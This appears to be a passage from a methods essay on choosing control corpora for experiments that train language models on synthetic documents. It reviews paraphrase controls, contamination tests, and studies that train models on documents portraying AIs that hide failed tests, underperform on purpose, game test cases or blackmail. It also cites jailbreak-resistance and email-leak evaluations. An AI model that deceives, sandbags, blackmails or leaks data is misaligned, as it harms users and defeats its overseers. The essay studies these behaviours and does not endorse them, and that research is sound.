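One answer about the advantages of solid-state drives scored 0.134 originally, 0.174 after GPT-4o lengthened it, and 0.163 after GPT-4o shortened the longer version. Comparing the original with the longer version gives a length effect of 0.040, while RATE, which compares the two rewrites, gives 0.010. Most of the difference may come from tidier formatting, which both rewrites have. But the shortened version may still be longer than the original, in which case RATE would underestimate the effect of length.

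### What the cancellation depends on

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. One is that the score is a sum, R = A(w, z) + B(ξ), where z stands for features that rewriting leaves alone (such as topic) and ξ for features it may change (such as spelling). The other is that ξ has the same distribution after every rewrite, whichever way the rewrite changes the attribute. Write ξ′ for these features after the first rewrite and ξ″ for them after the second. For an answer that originally has the attribute,

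E[δ] = A(1, z) + E[B(ξ″)] − A(0, z) − E[B(ξ′)] = A(1, z) − A(0, z).

The two B terms cancel because ξ′ and ξ″ have the same distribution. Individual rewrites can still contain different errors.

Typos fit the second assumption well, since GPT-4o corrects them in the first rewrite and has nothing left to correct in the second. But if each rewrite made a text slightly more formal, the second version would be more formal than the first, and δ would include the effect of the extra formality.

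The assumption can also fail when the attribute makes little sense for a text. One chatbot answer asked whether the user wanted to fold clothes to the same size or into perfect squares. After two rewrites for sentiment, it asked about folding them to be "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". In another case, the original answer asked what the user meant by "task rabbit", but the first rewrite explained what Task Rabbit was. The second rewrite kept the explanation, so both texts that RATE compared did something quite different from the original.

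### From scores to training corpora

A training experiment could copy this design by removing the deception from a set of articles, putting it back, and training one model on each version. A rewriter's errors can average out over many texts when a reward model scores each text separately, but a model in training learns from all of them together, and its behaviour need not be a sum of separate contributions. For the errors to cancel, the generator's habits must change Y by the same amount whether or not the target factor is present. The invented example in the first section breaks this condition because the effect of deception depended on who wrote the articles.

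The direction of the paraphraser's changes matters more than their size. If it adds a disclaimer whenever it writes about deception, thousands of documents in one corpus will contain disclaimers, and a model trained on that corpus may learn from them.

Deception is also harder to restore than a vowel. Once the first rewrite has removed the hidden test from an article, the second has to invent something for the AI to hide, so the treatment arm contains the generator's idea of deception instead of the journalist's. It is probably better to edit the slice once, then put the original and edited versions through the same paraphraser with the same instruction to keep the meaning and change the wording. The arms would still differ slightly, because the edited version has gone through one more rewrite. The researcher would also have to match the token counts again, since paraphrasing changes length.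 The paraphraser may also pass on traits of its own that no reader would notice.

Preference data allows another correction because its examples, unlike ordinary training documents, have labels showing which of two answers is better. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes training a reward model on answers that a language model has improved or worsened on one attribute. The rewrites may change other features too, so the method also places pairs of answers under a new question that makes that attribute irrelevant, and labels them as ties. This teaches the reward model to ignore the other changes.

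### How well a shared paraphraser hides the difference

The best direct evidence comes from research on detecting whether a model has trained on a particular dataset. One test, PaCoST, compares a model's confidence on original questions with its confidence on paraphrases. Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025), in *STAMP Your Content*, object that language models tend to favour text by language models, so a model's confidence can differ between the two even if it has seen neither. They instead have Llama 3 70B paraphrase each document several times, publish one version and keep the others private. A model that has trained on the published version should predict it better than the private ones.

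Rastogi and colleagues tested how easily a classifier could distinguish the versions using only word counts. They measured AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random text from one group above a random text from the other (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.86 across five datasets for originals versus paraphrases, and between 0.51 and 0.57 for published versus private paraphrases.

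They then continued pretraining a 1-billion-parameter model on 6.7 billion tokens that included one paraphrased copy of each of four benchmarks. Their test detected all four (p-values from 0.0000066 to 0.0007), while PaCoST detected only one. The paraphrases differed slightly by design, since each version contained a watermark, a small bias towards a randomly chosen set of words. When the paraphrases had no watermarks, the test still detected all four benchmarks, though less strongly.

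However, a check based on word counts may miss differences between the published and private versions in *STAMP*. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) compared original texts with GPT-4 paraphrases, which used words like "remarkable" and "moreover" much more often. A classifier using word counts scored 76.2% at telling the two apart, while a small neural network scored 99.0%.

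Even a weak difference between groups of text can mislead a sensitive statistical test. Zhao and colleagues shuffled one blogger's posts and divided them into groups. Their neural network could barely tell two of the groups apart (52.0 to 58.6%), yet an existing test wrongly indicated that a model had trained on posts it had never seen. This result doesn't show whether a model would use such a difference during training.

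### The GooseReason audit

*When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (Xin, 2026) used a paraphrased control corpus. The data came from GooseReason-0.7M, a set of 700,000 multiple-choice questions for reinforcement learning, with answers that a program can check. Lu and colleagues (2026) built it by hiding an important part of a real passage about mathematics, code or science and having a language model write plausible but wrong replacements. The right answer is therefore always the only option taken from the original text, so a model might learn to recognise that text without doing any reasoning.

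Xin first tested whether simple statistics could separate right answers from wrong ones. The five statistics were the share of rare words, the variability of word length, the variability of sentence length, the unpredictability of the characters, and how far the mix of nouns, verbs and so on departed from a reference. Two kinds of classifier gave these AUROCs:

| Questions | Boosted trees | Logistic regression | Number of options |
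|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.562 | 0.551 | 315,499 |
| Mathematics | 0.584 | 0.598 | 101,926 |
| Science | 0.583 | 0.569 | 102,414 |
| Code | 0.416 | 0.503 | 111,159 |

The difference was weak in mathematics and science, and code was an odd exception. Xin inspected ten code questions by hand and found that every wrong answer was a copy of the right one with a tiny change, such as < in place of >. The right and wrong answers therefore had nearly identical statistics.

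This explains the 0.503 from logistic regression well, but 0.416 is much too far below 0.5 to be chance with so many options. It could come from how the data was split. If options from one question ended up in both the training and test data, a right answer in the test data would have near-copies in the training data that were all wrong answers. Boosted trees can learn such local patterns and would tend to label the right answer as wrong. Logistic regression is too simple to do this.

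Xin then built the control corpus by rewriting every option, right or wrong, with Qwen2.5-3B. The model fully paraphrased the mathematics and science options. For code, it could only rename variables and change formatting and comments, because a free paraphrase might have fixed the planted bug and left the question with two right answers.

Xin trained one copy of Qwen3-1.7B on the original questions (the treatment arm) and another on the paraphrased ones (the control arm), using 1,000 questions per subject for each. Both copies then answered 900 new questions in three versions. The first version had the original options, and the second had only paraphrased options. The third, "adversarial" version also had paraphrased options, except for one wrong answer that Xin restored to its original wording. The exploitation gap is the accuracy on the second version minus the accuracy on the third.

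| Accuracy | Trained on original questions | Trained on paraphrased questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original options | 0.283 | 0.299 |
| Paraphrased options | 0.212 | 0.233 |
| One wrong answer restored | 0.191 | 0.207 |
| Exploitation gap | 0.021 | 0.027 |

Xin expected a larger gap in the treatment arm if its model had learned to rely on the artifact. The gap was slightly smaller, and Xin concludes that the artifact was detectable but unused at this training budget. By subject, the gaps for the treatment and control arms were 0.033 and 0.057 in code, −0.033 and −0.027 in mathematics, and 0.063 and 0.050 in science. (Xin's text says that the control gap matched or exceeded the treatment gap in science, but the figures show the opposite.)

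### Why the null result says little

Neither model had learned to answer the questions well. With four options, guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.25. Both models scored only slightly above this on the original questions and below it on the other two versions. In mathematics, the scores ranged from 0.103 to 0.167. Scores that low suggest that some outputs may not have contained a valid letter, since Xin limited them to 16 tokens.

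Training lasted 60 steps with a batch size of 8, so it covered at most 480 of the 3,000 questions. Each model also learned only from questions where its two attempts received different rewards. Xin does not report scores for the untrained model, so it is unclear whether either model learned anything from training, let alone a subtle shortcut.

The gaps are also very small, at 19 questions out of 900 in the treatment arm and 24 in the control arm. If we treat the two accuracies behind each gap as independent, each gap has a standard error of about 0.019, nearly as large as the gap itself. The difference between the gaps is −0.006, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.06 to 0.05. Using the same questions in each version probably narrows the real interval, but Xin trained only one model per arm, and differences between training runs would widen it.

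The adversarial version has a more basic problem. The shortcut would be to choose the original human text, but the restored wrong answer was itself generated. The options would therefore contain no human text, and a model that had learned the shortcut would have no particular reason to pick the restored answer. A better test would pair a human-written wrong answer with a generated right answer.

The published figures allow a more relevant comparison, of how much accuracy each model lost under paraphrasing. If the treatment model relied on human text, it should have lost more than the control when paraphrasing removed that text. The treatment model lost 0.071 and the control lost 0.066. This difference is also far smaller than the sampling error, so it doesn't show whether the treatment model relied on human text.

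The distinction between a detectable artifact and one that a model uses still matters, and other evidence supports it. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) cites Magar and Schwartz, who found that models can memorise test questions without using what they have memorised to answer them. Conversely, a model may use a feature that five surface statistics can't detect.

### When paraphrasing changes the difficulty

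Xin describes the two corpora as matched in difficulty, but both models did worse on paraphrased options, even the model trained on them. Qwen2.5-3B is a small model and may have garbled some answers while paraphrasing them. Paraphrasing also removes a legitimate clue, because the right answer came from the gap in the passage and fitted the surrounding sentences exactly, while a paraphrase may not.

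A larger paraphraser seems to do less damage. When Rastogi and colleagues tested five models on their paraphrased benchmarks, most scores changed by only a few points, and some rose. For example, Llama 3 8B rose from 61.1 to 61.8 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 51.8 to 54.9 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

But careful paraphrasing can still lower scores. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini paraphrase questions and used two automatic checks to discard any whose meaning had changed. Human annotators judged 92 to 98% of a sample of the remaining pairs to be equivalent. Average accuracy on GSM8K still fell for all 13 models, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. For Qwen3-1.7B, the model Xin trained, it fell from 83.1 to 77.4.

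This makes it hard to interpret a common test for benchmark contamination (test questions in a model's training data). The test compares scores on the original questions with scores on paraphrases and treats a drop as a sign of memorised wording. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports such drops on school science questions but acknowledges that some paraphrases changed the meaning. In *MathConstruct* (2025), only one of 12 models did noticeably worse on rephrased problems, by 4.0 ± 3.6 points, and the drop was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Even a significant drop of that size could come from sensitivity to wording rather than contamination.

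*The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) largely separated the two explanations by choosing ten models that passed three contamination tests. Paraphrasing the answer choices still changed whether these models answered correctly on 13 to 14% of questions. Some of this may be sensitivity to wording, but paraphrasing can also change a question's meaning. A more aggressive paraphrasing method turned "At what age can you vote?" into a question about the United States, which made the original answer wrong.

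Before training, a researcher who paraphrases a control corpus can check that the untrained model scores about the same on the original and paraphrased questions, and that a stronger model can still find a single right answer to each.

### When paraphrasing removes the target factor

A bug that depends on one character is unusually easy for a paraphraser to break, but prose has similar cases. If an article says that an AI "hid" a failed test, a paraphraser might write that the AI "did not report" it, which keeps almost the same facts but implies less deception. Since this happens in the treatment arm, the experiment would underestimate the effect of the original articles, and matching the arms more closely in style would not help. It would be safer to compare the strength of the target factor before and after paraphrasing, perhaps by having people rate a sample without knowing which version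 they have.

When the wording is the target factor, the experiment needs a paraphrase control. *Hubble* includes pairs of sentences with the same meaning, and only one sentence from each pair appeared in training. After as few as four copies, models began to assign a higher probability to the version they had seen, so they had evidently learned something about the wording as well as the meaning.

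Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, used rewritten test questions to find out how much exact wording contributes to contamination. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on either exact copies or rewritten versions of half the questions in a benchmark, with worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5. As a further control, they trained on documents that covered similar topics but did not contain the same problems. The table gives accuracy on the half used for training, or on the benchmark overall where there was no such half.

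| Fine-tuning data | MuSR (stories) | ZebraLogic (puzzles) | MBPP (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 36.9% | 46.4% |
| Exact copies | 87.9% | 48.4% | 63.0% |
| Rewritten versions | 85.7–87.5% | 28.0–39.2% | 55.1% |
| Similar documents | 65.3–68.6% | 22.9% | 48.8% |

On MuSR, exact wording made almost no difference, and similar documents barely helped. The gain must have come from something the copies and rewrites shared, such as the structure of the problems or the style of Claude's solutions.

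The ZebraLogic results are harder to interpret. Paraphrased puzzles gave 39.2%, about 9 points less than exact copies, so the exact wording might account for most of the gain. When the researchers also shuffled the puzzles and substituted their contents (colours became shapes, for example), accuracy fell to 28.0%, well below the model's score before fine-tuning. Losing the exact wording could remove the benefit of the copies but would not by itself make the model worse than before. Spiesberger and colleagues tentatively suggest that the heavier rewriting took both the puzzles and Claude's solutions too far from the test questions. Some of the 9 points lost to paraphrasing alone may have the same cause. The baseline was also contaminated, since about half of the ZebraLogic test set was already in Olmo 3's earlier training data.

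## Ordinary text and opposite-message documents as controls

Editing and paraphrasing both try to change one thing about an existing slice. Many experiments on generated documents use simpler controls. Some researchers train the control arm on the same amount of ordinary text, usually web pages or the model's pretraining mixture. Others have the generator write documents with the opposite message.

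The table compares each kind of control with the treatment arm, using the factors from the first section.

| Control arm | Quantity | Author | Topic and style | Target factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added text | Unmatched | Unmatched | Unmatched | Absent |
| Ordinary text | Matched | Unmatched | Unmatched | Absent |
| Opposite message | Matched | Matched | Mostly matched | Reversed |
| Neutral documents | Matched | Matched | Mostly matched | Absent |

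The last row is the more laborious option that these two replace, such as the corpus that Lowet and Kurzeja generated from a handbook.

### Ordinary text matched document by document

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, used an unusually careful ordinary-text control. They midtrained Qwen3-14B on synthetic documents about an AI that cares about animal welfare, mixed with an equal number of tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. For the control, they replaced each synthetic document with FineWeb-Edu text of the same length in tokens. They then trained both models on the same 200,000 examples of instructions, science and software engineering.

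Matching the token count of every document in the slice, and not only the total, rules out document length as an explanation for different results. Length matters because a corpus of short documents trains a model more on beginnings and endings and less on using distant context. But equal token counts don't mean equal amounts of text, because common words are often a single token while rare ones are split into several. Comparing characters per token in the two corpora is a quick way to check whether their vocabulary differs.

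The midtrained model scored 46 and the control 29 on a 100-point scale for how strongly a model's answers showed the animal-welfare behaviour. Without the control, one might credit the documents with all 46 points. The 17-point difference could come from the message about animals, the subject of AI behaviour in general, or the generator's style.

The midtrained model scored 92% on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, and the control scored 82%, though there is no obvious reason why documents about animal welfare would improve arithmetic. The difference may be chance, since each score is the average of only two runs, or the two corpora may have prepared the model differently for the later training. Either explanation could also account for part of the 17 points.

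Training on synthetic documents seems to have some side effects regardless of the documents' topic. Nutter and colleagues trained four copies of the post-trained Qwen3-14B, each on documents about a different habit, such as promoting itself or writing code that only passes known test cases. They asked each copy whether invented names unrelated to the documents, such as Orrenhaus Labs, were real or fictional. The original model gave "real" an average probability of 5.5%, and the four trained copies gave it 53 to 67%.

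Because this happened with all four habits, it can't depend much on any one of them. An experiment with a single habit and an ordinary-text control could easily miss this. Nutter and colleagues describe the case of a model that learns to lie about one subject and then lies about others. The lying may have generalised, or the training may have made the model worse at telling what is real. The problem was much smaller when the model was trained on the documents before post-training. In the midtraining experiment, the model's belief in invented names was only 5 points above the control's.

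### How much a model learns from the subject alone

The shipping experiment by Baines and colleagues shows how large the effect of topic and style can be. They trained one arm on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter and another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. The control arm was trained on the same total number of tokens, taken from unrelated documents in Dolmino, a pretraining mixture used for OLMo 3.

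The researchers tested the models on cases where the charter and profit favoured different crews. The results below are for Gemma 3 12B after 50 million tokens of midtraining and general instruction training, but before any practice at the dispatching task.

| Midtraining documents | Charter's choice | Most profitable choice | Another crew | No valid answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 38% | 17% | 39% | 6% |
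| Profit | 24% | 37% | 34% | 5% |
| Unrelated | 7% | 3% | 10% | 79% |

Compared with unrelated text, the charter documents raised charter-following by 31 points. The profit documents also raised it, by 17 points, even though they describe dispatchers with the opposite motive. The control model, trained on unrelated text, rarely gave a valid answer, whereas models trained on either set of dispatching documents learned enough about the task to name a crew. Among valid answers, the charter's choice made up about 40% in the charter arm, 25% in the profit arm and a third in the control arm. So most of the 31 points came from learning about dispatching in general.

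This problem largely disappeared after every arm had practised on 8,192 examples of the task, because nearly all answers were then valid. Researchers who use ordinary text as a control should therefore check that both models can do the task before comparing their choices.

### One template with two messages

Tice and colleagues made their two synthetic corpora from one template, which specified a situation, the action the AI took, the action it did not take and a list of topics. They entered the misaligned action as the one taken for the misaligned corpus and swapped the two actions for the aligned corpus. The generator had to explain why the AI chose one action over the other, so documents in both corpora discuss both actions.

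They did this for 2,671 of their test questions, with about 2,800 documents per question in each corpus. The documents included research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts and film summaries. Another 1,503 test questions, based on a textbook, had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. "Late" means that the documents came only in an extra billion tokens at the end of training, half of which were synthetic. The last column gives results on the questions with matching documents after fine-tuning and preference training, with no system prompt.

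| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| AI text filtered out | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Misaligned documents throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Aligned documents throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% |
| Misaligned documents, late | 74% | 68% | 46% |
| Aligned documents, late | 1% | 1% | 15% |

The comparison between 51% and 9% is a good one because both models trained on the same web text plus about 1% synthetic text, and the synthetic documents had the same generators, situations, formats and instructions. The 42-point difference must come mostly from which action the AIs took, or from things the generator writes differently when the action changes. The comparison between 45% and 9% also reflects the differences in source and training length mentioned earlier, and the unfiltered model had read no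 documents about the situations in the test.

The difference between the two corpora was still 34 points on the textbook questions, so most of the effect carried over to new situations. Recognising situations from the training text therefore doesn't explain the whole result.

The filtered run is an ordinary-text control for a subset of natural text. The researchers replaced web pages about AI with other web pages, so the kind of author is roughly matched, unlike in the comparisons with generated documents. The topic is not matched, and the filtered model probably knows very little about AI systems. Ignorance alone would push its rate of misaligned choices toward 50%, since each question has two options, but the rate fell to 31% and 22%. Perhaps the model answered as a responsible person would, because the aligned option often involves reporting a problem or asking for permission. To test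 whether bad portrayals of AI caused the unfiltered model's higher rate, researchers would have to remove only those portrayals and keep the rest of the text about AI.

### Why an opposite message can't show each side's contribution

Suppose that f is 1 for misaligned documents, −1 for aligned ones and 0 for neutral ones, with topic, style, author and quantity fixed. Then

Y(1) − Y(−1) = [Y(1) − Y(0)] + [Y(0) − Y(−1)].

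The left side is 51 − 9 = 42 points. The two brackets are the separate effects of the misaligned and aligned documents, and they depend on Y(0), which Tice and colleagues did not measure. If neutral documents had left the rate at 45%, the misaligned documents would have added 6 points and the aligned ones removed 36. If neutral documents had lowered it to 25%, the effects would have been 26 and 16 points, which also total 42.

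Tice and colleagues use the unfiltered model's 45% as the baseline and conclude that good examples have a much stronger effect than bad ones. This assumes that thousands of generated documents about AIs making difficult decisions would have no effect apart from their message. The results after post-training give some reason to doubt this, because both sets of documents lowered the rate of misaligned actions despite their opposite messages. The unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 35% of the time, compared with 13% for the model given aligned documents throughout and 27% for the model given misaligned documents throughout.

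They suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier for post-training to target. Something common to both corpora, such as their long explanations of why an AI made a decision, may instead lower the rate. A neutral corpus would help distinguish these possibilities. The model trained on it should also end up well below 35% if the shared features are responsible, and stay near 35% if bad examples are needed.

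The late runs complicate both explanations, because in those runs the misaligned documents did raise the final rate, to 46%. They also weaken the conclusion that bad examples have little effect, since the late misaligned documents raised the rate before post-training from 45% to 74%. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the reported standard errors, mostly one or two points, cover variation between prompts but not between runs.

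The generator may also have treated the two messages differently. One published document from the misaligned corpus, a textbook chapter about an AI that deliberately underperforms in a test, includes the disclaimer "The goal is not to endorse deception" and discusses safeguards against such behaviour. A chapter about an honest AI needs no such disclaimer. If many of the misaligned documents contain warnings like this, they partly argue against the behaviour they describe, which could help explain why they had a small effect when spread throughout training. Using the same template for both messages can't fix this, because the disclaimers depend on the message itself.

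The paper's appendices report no neutral synthetic arm. The closest is a test of two collections of stories about good AIs. One contains about 881 million tokens of classic novels, including *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to include an AI companion. The other contains 28,872 stories about a virtuous character, or about 346 million tokens. Both lowered misaligned choices much less than the documents based on test questions did. This is weak evidence that generated text about well-behaved AIs isn't enough by itself to produce the large effect. But the stories differ from the main documents in length, format and subject, and they still carry a positive message, so they can't supply Y(0).

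### Using both controls at once

Baines and colleagues included a charter arm, a profit arm and an ordinary-text arm, so their results show how far each message moved the model from the same baseline. The next table gives the percentage of choices that followed the charter after the models were trained on examples where charter and profit agreed. The last two columns give differences from the ordinary-text arm.

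| Model and midtraining tokens | Charter documents | Unrelated text | Profit documents | Effect of charter documents | Effect of profit documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, 50 million | 65% | 22% | 12% | +43 | −10 |
| Gemma 3 27B, 190 million | 75% | 43% | 12% | +32 | −31 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, 190 million | 90% | 37% | 5% | +53 | −32 |

The difference between the charter and profit arms is 53 points for the smallest model, with 12 billion parameters, and 63 points for the next one, with 27 billion. The middle column shows that the charter documents account for about four fifths of the difference in the smaller model but only half in the larger one. Part of the reason may be that the smaller model already followed the charter only 22% of the time, so the profit documents could not lower that rate much.

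The middle column is uncertain, however. For Gemma 3 27B, the researchers trained ordinary-text controls of four sizes, from 5 million to 190 million tokens, and these followed the charter 40%, 32%, 26% and 43% of the time. The rates do not rise or fall steadily with the amount of text, and each comes from one run, so much of the variation is probably chance. If the largest control had scored 26%, the measured effect of the charter documents would have been 49 points instead of 32.

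The charter and profit corpora are also less closely matched than the two corpora of Tice and colleagues. The researchers planned the charter corpus around 12 topics and the profit corpus around eight, and did not ask the generator to mention the rival rule in either. As a result, one corpus discusses deferrals and registry ranks, and the other discusses wages and mobilisation fees. The charter also has several rules to learn, while the profit documents have only one. The arms therefore differ in content as well as in motive.

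### Replacing demonstrations with descriptions

Seven of the charter's rules can decide which crew gets a job. In another experiment, Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples that always followed the charter, but only five of the seven rules decided the answer in any example. The other two, a weekly limit on jobs and a preference for crews with more deferrals, appeared only in the midtraining documents. On these two rules, GLM-4.5-Air chose correctly 19% of the time after unrelated text and 53% after charter documents. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 26% and 37%.

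These figures don't show which part of the documents helped. About half of the charter corpus was worked examples, in which a dispatcher applies a rule to particular crews. The rest described the rules and the dispatchers' attitude to them. For the two rules in question, the researchers replaced the worked examples with the same number of tokens of description and trained the models again.

A matched document is a much closer control than unrelated text. In one published pair, the generator wrote two company memos about correcting an allocation record, using the same specification and audience for both. One memo works through the deferrals of four crews, tied on the first two criteria, to find the winner. The other explains why deferrals matter and how to correct mistakes.

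Without the worked examples, the improvement was smaller in both models. Baines and colleagues write that it fell "by a factor of 0.73" for GLM-4.5-Air and 0.35 for Gemma 3 27B. If these figures are the share lost, the improvement fell from 34 points to about 9 in GLM-4.5-Air and from 11 points to about 7 in Gemma 3 27B. If they are the share left, it fell to about 25 and 4 points, respectively.

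The figures are clearer in a related test on Gemma 3 12B, in which the researchers removed worked examples of every rule and fine-tuned on cases where charter and profit agreed. The model followed the charter 22% of the time after unrelated text, 37% after descriptions alone and 65% after the usual mixture. The usual mixture therefore raised the rate by 43 points over unrelated text. Based on the descriptions-only control, 28 of those points came from having worked examples and 15 from everything else about the documents, including their subject and generator.

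The 28 points may be an underestimate, because the descriptions still contain some examples. The published memo without a worked example still explains that one crew, with three deferrals, takes precedence over another, with one. A researcher could look for such leftovers by searching the descriptions for crew names next to numbers.

### When ordinary text is the right control

A developer deciding whether to add a synthetic corpus usually wants to know whether it will improve the model more than additional ordinary text would. A control model trained on that ordinary text provides this comparison. If the synthetic documents help partly because they are clearly written, or because they mention AI at all, the developer still gets that benefit and doesn't need to subtract it from the measured effect.

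For example, Nutter and colleagues tested 120-billion-parameter models that Cho and colleagues had midtrained either on constitutional documents mixed with ordinary text or on the ordinary text alone. In one test, the model has an opportunity to blackmail somebody. Cho and colleagues reported blackmail rates before fine-tuning of 0% with the documents and 19% without them. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, Nutter and colleagues measured 32.5% with the documents and 45% without them. The documents still lowered the rate by 12.5 points, but they would have looked harmful if the fully trained document model had been compared with the ordinary-text model from before fine-tuning (32.5% against 19%).

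Ordinary text also keeps a generator's habits out of the control arm, provided few of its pages are model-written. A generated neutral corpus may change the model's behaviour in ways nobody has measured, and researchers can check for this by adding an ordinary-text arm. The difference between the two arms estimates the combined effect of topic, style and author. Separating out the author's effect would require a crossed design with several generators.

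Ordinary text also has the advantage of costing nothing to write, but the saving is small compared with the cost of training. Tice and colleagues paid about $500 per billion tokens of synthetic text, so a neutral corpus as large as their aligned one (5.5 billion tokens) would cost about $2,750. That is less than a tenth of the $35,000 they estimate it cost to train each of their models from scratch. When the documents come only in the last billion tokens, the extra training is cheap too, and a researcher can usually afford both controls.

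## Generated neutral documents matched in length, style and structure

Tice and colleagues did not measure how a model behaves after training on the same amount of generated text in the same style but with neither message. A corpus of neutral documents makes this measurement possible, but the researcher must choose a subject to replace the target factor. Researchers have used careful workmanship, engineering trade-offs, urban density and baking, and several of these supposedly neutral subjects seem to have changed the models' behaviour.

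### One pipeline and two reference documents

Lowet and Kurzeja tested whether text based on Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the principles it wants Claude to follow, could make small open models safer. For the control, they had Claude Fable 5.1 write a handbook on careful work that imitates the constitution's structure and tone. The constitution has 39 sections and about 34,000 tokens, while the handbook has 42 and about 21,000. The handbook gives advice about method, in sections such as "The four marks of careful work" and "Mistakes and spoiled work", but contains nothing about ethics, honesty, harm, power or relations between people, and never mentions AI.

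Claude Opus 5 then turned each reference document into a corpus, first extracting principles from it. Lowet and Kurzeja guided the extraction with one sentence per corpus. For the constitution, the sentence described the behaviour they wanted to counteract, an AI "willing to take extreme action to advance its interests". For the control handbook, it described an assistant that gives people practical help with everyday things. They used 40 principles from the constitution but only 25 from the handbook, because careful work has fewer distinct principles than ethical behaviour.

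Next, Claude invented situations that put each principle under pressure. It wrote 10 types of situation per principle, with 10 concrete scenarios per type for the constitution and 12 for the control, for totals of 4,000 and 3,000 scenarios. In a constitution scenario, a user might have a reasonable goal that they could reach by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight. Lowet and Kurzeja gave each control scenario one of 43 everyday subjects, such as cooking, astronomy or home repair. They excluded conflicts between people and trade-offs between their interests, because those would recreate the constitution's dilemmas.

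Claude wrote conversations in which a user asks an AI assistant for advice, which make up about 11% of the tokens, and stories with an AI character, which make up the rest. For each conversation, Claude drafted the user's message and a trial answer. A fresh copy of Claude used the trial answer to make the message more realistic, then discarded the answer. Claude wrote a new answer using the relevant section of the constitution or handbook, and another fresh copy revised this answer to fit that section. In the constitution stories, the AI character shows qualities such as composure in a difficult conversation, while the control stories describe how it goes about its work.

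Finally, Claude scored every document from 0 to 10 for quality or realism and for how well it fitted its reference document. Lowet and Kurzeja discarded low-scoring documents and any that mentioned Claude or Anthropic.

### Removing stock phrases

The two corpora differed in wording even though they came from the same generator and nearly the same instructions. In the constitution corpus, 33.6% of system prompts (the instructions that come before a user's message) began with "Deployment context:". Lowet and Kurzeja traced this to a phrase in their own template. They reworded it, then deleted documents until this opening and similar stock phrases each appeared in under 1% of the corpus. A separate search of the control corpus found five patterns that were much rarer in the constitution corpus. For example, 60% of the control openings began with "This assistant", compared with 11% of the constitution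 ones. They reduced each pattern to its rate in the constitution corpus.

This work is useful, but it may have helped match the training less than the percentages suggest. The models read the system prompts but weren't trained to predict them, so a habit found only in system prompts could influence a model only indirectly. System prompts also appear only in the advice conversations, about a ninth of the text. Stock phrases in the stories would matter much more.

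| | Constitution corpus | Control corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Advice conversations | 1,960 | 1,995 |
| Stories | 16,321 | 16,294 |
| All documents | 18,281 | 18,289 |
| Tokens | 45.08 million | 45.83 million |
| Advice scenarios that became documents | 49% | 67% |

The corpora match very closely in size and are about equally varied, though the control is slightly more varied on most measures. The last row shows a difference in selection. Claude refused to draft about 10% of the constitution prompts but only 3% of the control prompts, and the filters also removed more of the constitution conversations. The constitution corpus therefore probably lacks some of the most extreme dilemmas in the original plan.

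The neutral documents cover very different subjects from the documents they are matched to. Lowet and Kurzeja compared the 5,000 most common words in each corpus and found an overlap of 0.38 for the conversations and 0.46 for the stories, while two halves of the same corpus had overlaps of 0.79 and 0.92. Much of this gap was deliberate, because writing about oversight and honesty requires different words from writing about gardening. But the control therefore removes quarrels, divided loyalties and most situations in which an assistant might have to disappoint somebody, as well as values. A difference between the arms measures the combined effect of all these things.

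### A control that changed the model

Lowet and Kurzeja trained adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters attached to a model whose own weights stay fixed. One kind, the LoRA adapter, adds a small correction to some of the model's weight matrices. The other, which I'll call a steering adapter, adds a trained vector to the model's internal activations, with a strength that depends on those activations. They trained three adapters of each kind on each corpus using the base version of Qwen3.5-4B, then attached them to the version already trained to act as an assistant.

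The table gives averages over the three LoRA adapters. The first column is the score of the model with no adapter, and the others show changes in percentage points, where positive is better. The last column is for an adapter made by subtracting the control adapter from the constitution adapter.

| Measure | No adapter | Constitution | Control | Constitution minus control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisted single-message attempts to get harmful answers | 65.1% | +31.9 | −12.7 | +30.9 |
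| Resisted attempts spread over a conversation | 2.9% | +14.3 | +3.4 | +30.1 |
| Answered harmless requests, easier set | 95.0% | −17.0 | −3.8 | −19.3 |
| Answered harmless requests, harder set | 23.6% | −3.7 | +17.6 | −8.1 |
| Passed coding tasks | 45.8% | −24.4 | −6.6 | −20.8 |

The control was meant to be unrelated to safety, but it made the model noticeably easier to talk into harmful answers with a single message. It could hardly make the model worse in longer conversations, where the unmodified model already failed about 97% of the time. The control also made the model refuse far fewer of the harder harmless requests. However, the control LoRA adapters improved the model's resistance by around 20 points on one of the four single-message tests, and slightly increased refusals on the easier set of harmless requests.

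The steering adapters show how a control can expose a misleading result. In one test, the model works as an email assistant and can leak embarrassing information to achieve its goal. The unmodified model did so 39% of the time. The constitution steering adapters lowered this rate by 38 points, but the control steering adapters also lowered it by 24 points. A leak counted only if the model used its email tool, and the control steering adapters lowered scores on a separate test of tool use from 78% to 45%, so they may have reduced leaks by making the model worse at sending email. The constitution steering adapters lowered tool-use scores by about 29 points, so this could also explain part of their reduction in leaks. The LoRA results are more convincing on this test because the constitution adapter cut leaks by 38 points and the control adapter did not reduce them.

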